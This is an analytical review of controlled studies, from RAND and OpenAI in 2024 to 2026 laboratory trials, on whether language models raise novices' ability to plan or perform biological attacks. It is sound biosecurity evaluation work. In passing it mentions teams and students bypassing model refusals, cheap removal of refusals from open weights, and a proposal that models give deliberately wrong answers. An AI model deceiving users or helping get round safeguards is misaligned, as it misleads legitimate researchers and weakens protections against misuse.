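The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published the first of the controlled studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of three to play malicious groups and write a plan for a biological attack. Most teams were meant to include a strategist, someone with experience of biology and someone used to language models. They had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours, which is far more realistic than an hour in a classroom.

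The researchers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a language model that RAND called LLM A, and a third had the internet and another model, LLM B. Only four of the 12 main teams were therefore controls. RAND did not name the models, which were available in the summer of 2023.

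Four biology specialists and four security specialists judged the plans. They scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility separately, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The judges who gave the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, the whole group discussed the plan, and then everyone scored it again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert opinion.

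RAND calculated a plan's viability by multiplying its two average scores and taking the square root. This gives a lower result than an ordinary average when a plan is good in one respect and very poor in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37. An ordinary average would have been nearly 2.9.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
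|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. The strongest sign of a benefit was in operational feasibility, where teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

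The models may have helped a little without the study detecting it. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. (Twenty times looks closer, because the number of teams needed grows with the square of the precision.) The models clearly did not turn these teams into competent planners, since every plan had serious flaws. Even an improvement of 0.8 points would have left the average plan in the range that RAND called problematic.

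The companies' safeguards were still on, although RAND gave the teams some guidance on bypassing them. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and several of its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. Another team praised LLM B for supplying the information they needed, but got the lowest score of the 12. RAND did not test a model without safeguards, so it could not tell how much the refusals had hindered the teams.

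Three extra teams worked on the third scenario, all with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. These two teams were the most like the novices people worry about, but no similar team worked without a model for comparison.

The last team was skilled at getting round safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Only four judges scored its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success to careful reading of scientific papers, and thought these papers might be a more worrying source of information than the models. They also concluded that who was in a team mattered more than whether it had access to a model.

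### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

At the end of the same month, OpenAI published a larger study of individuals, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 experts with doctorates in biology and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4.

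Every participant did five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks about different agents so that nobody who finished them all would have a complete plan for any one weapon. Participants had up to five hours and typically took about three. A virology expert marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the marks. OpenAI used a model for a third check. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out.

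| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse | Standard version |
| Gain in accuracy, out of 10 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness, out of 10 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI called these gains mild and found none of them statistically significant. GPT-4 did not save participants time or make the tasks seem easier. Participants showed little innovation in their answers, with or without the model, though they may simply have preferred familiar methods they knew would work.

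The experts had a better version of GPT-4 than the students did, so OpenAI's design can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version. Either could explain why GPT-4 appears in the table to have helped experts more. Students sometimes ran into refusals, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get round them. Unfortunately, the group with the weaker version was also the one closer to the novices that most safety policies are about. Even the students weren't really novices, since their median age was 25 and OpenAI acknowledged that they were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

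The gain in completeness may also be exaggerated, because language models write long, detailed answers, whereas someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down. But the study may also have understated GPT-4's usefulness, because OpenAI did not let it browse the web or use other tools, and a few people in the model group never used it.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it considered more worrying. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except the first, choosing an agent.

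### Was the gain in accuracy significant?

Whether OpenAI found a significant effect depends on how many comparisons one counts. The company used five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 92% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold here to 0.1%. None of the differences OpenAI found had a p-value below that.

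OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore made no correction. It didn't say whether this applied to the experts or the students, but the experts' gain was more than three times the students'.

The Bonferroni correction seems too strict for OpenAI's question. Total accuracy is the obvious summary of whether a model helped someone, and a reader who cares only about that has no reason to require stronger evidence just because OpenAI also measured innovation and perceived difficulty. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness on the same task probably are.

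But OpenAI did not report choosing total accuracy as its main measure before it saw the results, and the correction is meant to guard against picking the best-looking measure afterwards. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and so make it easier for a gain to count as significant.

OpenAI itself had doubts about relying on statistical significance. It wanted the study to give early warning that a model might be dangerous. Standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, but missing a real danger may do far more harm. OpenAI nevertheless kept the correction. It reasonably said that the result was inconclusive and that the research version of GPT-4 may have improved experts' access to information about biological threats. A second trial with total accuracy fixed in advance as the main measure could have settled the question.

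### Meta's Llama 3 trial

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, describes a study in which teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, connected to web search, tools for running code and a collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

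These tools made Meta's test tougher than OpenAI's, since GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned in training. Specialists scored the plans for every stage of an attack and went through a Delphi process similar to RAND's. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3 overall, for either size of model, or for either biological or chemical attacks. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

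This result is hard to weigh. Meta said a preliminary study had shown that its sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of teams, their scores, the p-values or the size of effect the trial could detect. Readers therefore can't tell whether Llama 3 made no difference or helped by an amount the trial was too small to confirm. The separate results add little reassurance because each comes from only some of the teams and would be even more likely to miss an effect.

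Meta also does not specify in its account of the trial whether Llama 3 could refuse requests. This matters more for Meta than it did for OpenAI, because Meta publishes its models' weights, and the Llama 2 hackathon had already shown how cheaply someone could remove a model's refusals.

### How people read the results

The results from RAND and OpenAI justified some scepticism about the warnings of 2023, although a finding of no significant difference did not rule out modest help. If those models had made it easy for anyone to plan an attack, RAND's teams should have produced at least one good plan with 80 hours per person. But neither study gave much information about true novices or about novices using models without safeguards, and neither could show what later models would do.

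Some readers drew stronger conclusions from these results. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, treated RAND's report as a near reversal of RAND's more worried assessment from the year before. It also cited OpenAI's study to support the view that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, and presented the episode as a warning against regulating too early.

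ITIF was right that the early warnings went beyond the evidence. But OpenAI's study only weakly supported ITIF's argument, because OpenAI had found a positive effect and was unsure whether it was real and how much it mattered.

In a summary of the study, RAND stated that using the existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. That is accurate, but the study could measure little. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the full report, where they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

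The view that ITIF cited came from a white paper by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024), whose conclusion covered only the models of the time. Commission staff wrote the paper with input from the commissioners, and it included a notice that its contents were not necessarily the commission's official position. People who quoted the paper as the commission's position usually left out this notice.

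In *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer said they had shared earlier alarming claims, including in a newsletter, and so felt they should publicise the negative result too. They also noted how much RAND's scores depended on who was in each team.

By December 2024, Peppin and colleagues had reviewed the published studies and concluded that publicly available models did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack. They also criticised press coverage, which often featured the heads of think tanks and AI companies and helped push the subject up the political agenda before there was much evidence.

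Their summary made the evidence look slightly more consistent than it was. They wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND's teams had done slightly worse with a model. They also counted Anthropic's report of "minor uplift" from Claude 3 among these studies, although they noted in their own table that its statistical significance was unclear. As they pointed out, Gryphon Scientific had been involved in most of the studies, so the results were not entirely independent.

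The findings began to change with the next generation of models, and some RAND researchers later argued that the risk had risen. In early 2025 Anthropic described a small controlled study in which its latest model somewhat improved novices' performance on weapons-related planning tasks. Even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

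## Do current models help novices with hard biology problems on paper?

The best evidence that models now help novices more than a search engine does comes from a study that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026. The researchers were from SecureBio, the University of Oxford, the University of California, Berkeley, and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer or on paper. The models in the study date from mid-2025.

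Ten of the participants had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology. They answered written questions over about two months, and each alternated between having access to models and having only the web. The other 47 could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single task that required code or a long series of design steps.

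In earlier trials, people typically used one model. In this trial, participants with model access could put the same question to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, once Anthropic released it, Claude Opus 4. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report. The internet-only control group had ordinary web search without AI summaries.

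The tasks came from eight sets, and each task had a time limit of between 90 minutes and 13 hours. Participants recorded their best guess and their confidence every 30 minutes. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last check.

### The scores

Zhang and colleagues measured how much more accurate novices were with models using an odds ratio, not a risk ratio, and found a value of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Estimated accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly a fourfold increase in the odds but a three-and-a-half-fold increase in accuracy. If accuracy without a model was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with one.

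These percentages come from a statistical model that adjusts for variability, so they aren't simple averages of the scores on each set. The table below gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues state as numbers. A dash means they show the score only in a chart or don't report one.

| Task set | Time limit | Web only | With models | Specialists | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
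| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on very hard academic questions | 4 hours | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |
| ABC-Bench, task on DNA fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
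| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with models also did better than the control group on World-Class Biology, the eighth set, so they were ahead on seven of the eight. The paper calls the fourfold rise on the pathogen test the most extreme case, but the virology scores rose more than fivefold.

The virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests all use strict marking, which accounts for part of these large ratios. If a virology question again has six statements, each judged independently, a score of 5.1% means judging about 61% of them correctly, which is not much better than guessing. A score of 27.7% would mean about 81%, slightly above the 78% that corresponds to the specialists' score. This is a substantial improvement, though it sounds less dramatic than a fivefold one. The advantage doesn't depend on strict marking. Zhang and colleagues also counted how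 many changes each answer needed to become correct, and answers from people with models needed fewer at every check.

ABC-Bench tests whether someone can use biology software and program laboratory equipment. The largest gap in the study was on its task about DNA fragments, which only about 15 people attempted. The scores are consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with models and one of six without. If those counts are right, the difference is barely statistically significant, and different outcomes for two or three people could have changed the result. People with models also did better on a task about laboratory robots. Nobody in either group scored any points on the remaining task.

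Novices with models beat specialists on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, all except molecular biology. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialists, who could use the web but had at most 30 minutes for the multiple-answer tests, while the novices had 90. The extra time might not matter to an attacker, but because of it the result doesn't show that novices now know more than virologists.

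On most problem sets, the scores of people without models stayed roughly flat as they spent more time, while the scores of people with models often kept rising. Scale AI also reports that the advantage often grew the longer people worked. Models therefore seem to have done more than save a few hours of searching.

### Why did models often do better alone?

Many of the novices would have scored higher if they had pasted each question into a model and copied its answer. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored almost twice as high as novices using models. On the virology test, o3 alone scored 43.8%, and TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The novices had access to both models and scored 27.7% on 60 of the test's questions. If o3 would have scored about the same on those 60, the novices got a little under three-fifths of the improvement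 they would have gotten by copying its answers.

One likely reason is that participants didn't know when to trust the models. In their notes, they mentioned checking a model's output in about 83% of cases and expressed doubt about which of several models was right in 52%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This doesn't prove that deferring caused the higher scores, since people may defer more readily on questions where the models agree.

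Comparing participants with the best model is also a little harsh, because they couldn't know in advance which model would do best. On the pathogen test, they scored almost exactly the same as the average model, which is what they would have scored on average by copying a model chosen at random.

These results matter for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best it can do. Testing a model alone may overestimate how much most novices will get out of it, while a trial with novices may underestimate how much it could give someone who has learned to use it well, so neither score can replace the other. Copying a model's answers works best on a test, where someone else has framed the problem and often supplied the possible answers.

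People with models were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for people without models. Someone with a model but no answer key would still have trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

Humanity's Last Exam seems to show the opposite pattern. Novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended problems. That seems a lot to infer from 18 questions, since each is worth more than five percentage points. Some participants had also found questions from this set posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using it early.

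### Did safeguards get in the way?

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. This figure comes from notes participants wrote after each task, not from a survey question. A language model classified the notes and found signs of difficulty with safeguards in 10.4% of cases. The 89.6% is the remainder, so it would include anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it.

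The percentages seem to be shares of cases rather than of people. Only 57 people took part, but the published percentages for those with models all fit a total of 77 (89.6% is 69 out of 77). Each case is probably one person's work on one task set, so the same person could count several times.

Safeguards didn't prevent a large improvement in scores. But many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory problems that a legitimate researcher might ask about, so the result is weaker evidence of how safeguards handle obviously dangerous requests. When the researchers ran four models alone on the long virology task, two refused most or all of it.

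The result also depends on which models people used. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4. SecureBio has since found that the newer GPT-5.4, like Opus 4, refuses a substantial share of the questions on the pathogen and molecular biology tests. Novices who relied on those two models would probably report more trouble.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They didn't compare the two in an experiment. Honest biologists would also find it hard to trust a model that sometimes misled people on purpose.

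### How far could the design have exaggerated the gap?

The study's main weakness is that its non-STEM group, which produced the results on six of the eight task sets, had only ten people. Each of them worked both with and without models, so differences in ability matter less. The results are fairly good evidence that models helped these ten, but the group is too small to show how much models would help beginners in general. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, and two of the ten had studied computing, so they may have been better than average at using the tools.

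Participants also knew whether they had a chatbot. Most of those answering written questions worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues reasonably say that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave those without a chatbot little reason to persist with a question they knew would be easier with one. The rules let them stop when they were stuck. An attacker with only a search engine might try harder, so the control scores may understate what such an attacker could do.

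Other problems would have made the gap look smaller. Participants without models could find some LAB-Bench questions online too, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some of them secretly used a chatbot. Claude Opus 4 became available to participants with models halfway through the study, but the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the questions were good. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists the pathogen, molecular biology and World-Class Biology tests as non-public. Keeping them private stops people and models from finding the answers, but readers have to trust SecureBio, which both wrote the tests and took part in the study.

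None of this seems likely to account for the whole gap. The rise from 5% to 28% on the virology test is too large for a bit of lost motivation to explain, and the 47 programmers, whom the researchers did assign at random, also showed a large gap on the DNA task. But the ratio of 4.16 is specific to these people, questions and models, and a similar study could easily find a ratio of two or six.

### What happened when everyone had the key paper?

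On the long virology task, people with models did no better than people without them. Participants spent up to two hours learning the background, then worked through six connected parts. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper the task was based on. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People without models did better on three parts, and people with them did better on one.

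Zhang and colleagues think that handing out the paper removed most of the models' advantage, because people no longer had to search the literature and only had to understand the paper. If they are right, much of a model's help to a novice comes from finding the right source among thousands. This explanation fits what happened when the researchers ran the models on the task without the paper, since those that answered consistently found suitable literature for themselves. RAND's most successful planning team in 2023 also owed its score to careful reading of scientific papers.

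This would make "it's already on the internet" a weak defence of a model's answer. On the virology test, people without models could search the whole internet and got about one question in 20 right. The information may have been public, but they didn't know where to look or couldn't recognise it when they saw it. It would also mean that a teacher or hired expert who named the right paper might help a novice nearly as much as a model.

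The evidence for this is thin, though. Only about 15 people did the task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from models. The task also differed from the others in several ways besides providing the paper. Programmers don't seem to get less from chatbots in general, since similar people showed the study's largest gap on the DNA task, where they weren't given the key source. A better test would give the paper to half the people in each condition. If searching is the main obstacle, the paper should help the control group much more than it helps people with models.

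Zhang and colleagues also infer that correcting mistakes may explain the gains better than finding information does. From participants' notes, they estimated that models raised the share of responses with a major correction by 37 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 67. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw counts, in which major corrections appeared at least once in 17% of cases with models and 10% without. When asked which kind of help was most useful, participants most often chose explanations of concepts (35%) or finding information (25%), and only 12% chose error detection. Finding information seems the better explanation for now, but mostly because the evidence for error correction is so uncertain.

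### Is there anything newer?

No one appears to have repeated the study with models from 2026. The closest follow-up, a trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, had only ten novices use each model to write plans on paper. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one outlier strongly affected the results. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but that doesn't follow from comparing the two models with each other.

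*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests whether language models can use specialised biological design software to design proteins. The results suggest that models could reduce the expertise this work requires, but the researchers leave a comparison of people with and without models to future studies.

Models working alone have continued to improve. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that the latest score 55% to 61% on the virology test, about the same as teams of top virologists. If novices again got nearly three-fifths of the available improvement, they would score around 35%. This is a rough guess because newer models may refuse more questions and people may have become better at using models.

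The same goes for the programming tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares models on ABC-Bench with biologists with doctorates and at least two years of coding experience. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, including the one on which every novice in Zhang and colleagues' study scored zero. A new trial would probably need harder problems as well as newer models.

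A novice who can solve these problems may still be unable to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which appeared the same month, found that novices with model access had no significant advantage in completing a laboratory workflow. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, points out that novices might not have to do that work themselves. They could design an experiment with a model and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, but researchers have barely studied this combination.

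## Does the advantage carry over to a real laboratory?

Models made novices about four times as accurate on written tasks, but the largest trial in a real laboratory found no clear gain of that kind. In the summer of 2025, a research non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and let about half of them use the best language models of the time. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Four people with models and five without them finished the main sequence of tasks.

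The published laboratory trials all concern biology, so nobody knows whether the same would hold for chemical, radiological or nuclear work.

### What the novices had to do

Participants could have at most two weeks of prior hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so they were newer to laboratory work than to biology. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work.

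The study had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which models building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless stand-ins, including a virus that doesn't cause disease and can't reproduce on its own. Participants received the virus's genetic material ready-made, so nobody carried a project from beginning to end.

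The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a procedure, work out which equipment they needed, and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Apart from safety training, the only instruction they received was a four-hour course on using language models, which everyone took before being randomly assigned to a group.

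The model group had everything the internet-only control group had, plus every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including GPT-5 once it came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The tasks were also harmless, so refusals were probably not much of an obstacle.

Two couriers collected the finished samples and mixed the groups' work together, so the scientists who assessed it didn't know which samples came from people with models. This blinding matters partly because one of the trial's three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models that participants used. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

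### The main result

Before the work began, the researchers publicly registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

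The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions, gave lower forecasts of 12% and 27%, but these were also far too high.

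Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would mean a rise from the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate to about 12%, which the trial would probably have missed.

The confidence interval for the absolute difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. The researchers had planned for a gap of nearly 22 points and the forecasters had predicted 15, both well outside the interval. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but its data are hard to reconcile with the large one that forecasters expected.

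Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's written tests in 2024, was one of the trial's two senior authors. One of the organisers wrote in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The organiser also valued the trial for establishing how well novices do without models, which people had disagreed about.

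### Signs of help on separate tasks

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants. The rounded success rates come from Active Site's own summary of the trial, and the rest comes from the paper.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
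| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and multiplying while moving them to fresh containers, gives the best evidence of a benefit (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four for those without models. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

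That last result warrants caution. The researchers used one-sided tests, as OpenAI had in its GPT-4 study, and did not correct for testing several tasks. Leaving people out after random assignment can also unbalance the groups, though 64 people remained in each. The result for all participants, which is suggestive but not conclusive, deserves more weight.

The apparent lead in virus production is weaker than it looks, and much of it could reflect the cell culture result. According to the paper, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so more people with models than without qualified to try. Among those who qualified, 14 of 53 with models produced the virus (26%), compared with 9 of 42 without models (21%).

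The researchers also changed the definition of success in that task. After the trial had ended, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure, because the small volumes of material they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. As a result, 14 people in the model group succeeded at the task, while only 10 reached the milestone that was supposed to mark partial progress. This was possible because the milestone measured something else, but it does suggest that the pass marks were somewhat arbitrary.

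Measuring how far people got depends less on pass marks. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17 steps, presumably because it counts them differently.) A statistical analysis of the furthest step each person reached gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped.

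These leads amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. People with models were also more likely to start a task, which gave them an advantage at every later step. Even so, getting someone started is a form of help. A novice with more than eight weeks might turn an early lead into a finished result, but the trial can't show whether that would happen.

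### The pooled estimate of 1.42

Summaries of the trial often quote a different number, a 1.42-fold increase in success on a "typical" task. The researchers calculated it after seeing how few people had finished the core sequence. They combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with weak assumptions about the likely size of an effect and updates them with the data. The model estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, on the assumption that effects on related tasks are similar. It also accounts for differences in people's laboratory skill.

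The estimated ratio was 1.42. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. For the core sequence alone, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

This is weaker evidence than the registered result, mainly because Hong and colleagues chose the method after the fact and could have picked, perhaps unintentionally, one that made a faint pattern look clearer. As a partial safeguard, they compared four versions of the statistical model, selected one by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to, and reported that the others gave broadly similar pooled results.

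The 1.42 is also a prediction for a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, and how much such tasks vary was estimated from only five tasks. Two of those, measuring liquids and measuring RNA, were not part of the core sequence. Measuring liquids was so easy that 78% of people managed it without a language model, so no model could have raised the success rate by more than about 29%. An average that includes such a task isn't a good guide to how much models help with the hard parts.

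Hong and colleagues say that their upper limit probably rules out an average effect of more than 2.6-fold. That seems fair for these participants and models, and the registered result happens to have the same upper limit. But both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, so the pooled estimate makes a small benefit more plausible but doesn't establish one.

### Where the models went wrong

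People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This may be because novices didn't know how to get good help. The METR post points out that 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although images could have helped them find out what had gone wrong. But the number of images a person uploaded didn't predict success either.

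Another interpretation is that the models often gave bad help. They gave workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the cloning task they frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but they requested correct materials at about the same rate.

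In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at the cloning task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They used conversation transcripts and laboratory notebooks to work out what each person in the model group had tried. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right components from a set and then a suitable method for joining them. People can make both choices entirely on a computer, so one would expect models to be good at them.

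Of the 77 people, 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues arrived at the 29 by checking which components people used in their last attempt. Only 33 had the right combination, and four of those had chosen the wrong method. The original analysis counted what people requested instead. Sixty requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, so lack of practical skill looked like the main reason that only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested other components as well as the right ones.

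The success rate for the practical work was therefore 12 of 29, or 41%, instead of the 12 of 56, or 21%, that the original figures implied. Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 17 had a workable plan but couldn't carry it out, and 31, nearly half, were using the wrong components or method when they stopped. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice.

The new figures also have limits. They count only the last attempt, so someone who started with the right components, spoiled the experiment through clumsiness, and then switched to the wrong ones would be counted as failing because of the choice. People who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, so 41% is probably higher than the others would have achieved with a correct plan, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as an upper figure. Their counts cover only the model group,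 so they can't show whether people who relied on the web chose better or worse. About 18% of the internet-only group succeeded at cloning, slightly more than in the model group, so perhaps the models' mistakes cancelled out whatever help they gave.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested models from 2026 and found that they no longer made several of the mid-2025 models' consequential mistakes and coped much better with badly written questions. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know what information to include when they ask for help.

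Better advice might have raised the success rate in the model group to 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people who requested materials used the right components and method, and that 41% of them then succeeded, so that about 25 completed the task. It is optimistic for the reasons above, and it covers only one of the three tasks. It also assumes that people would follow correct advice, which the novices in Zhang and colleagues' on-paper study often failed to do.

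### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much smaller study, had produced a result more favorable to the models. Its participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and five had only the internet. Each had two attempts to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days.

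| | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Even the difference on the first attempt could easily be luck. If the model had no effect, a split at least that favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers had also decided to help anyone who got stuck, for example by having an expert suggest how to word another prompt or give brief guidance before a second attempt. This was a reasonable way to find out where people struggled, but the scores don't measure what novices can do alone.

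The observations are more useful than the scores. In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with speech and a live camera feed. They found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed down the work.

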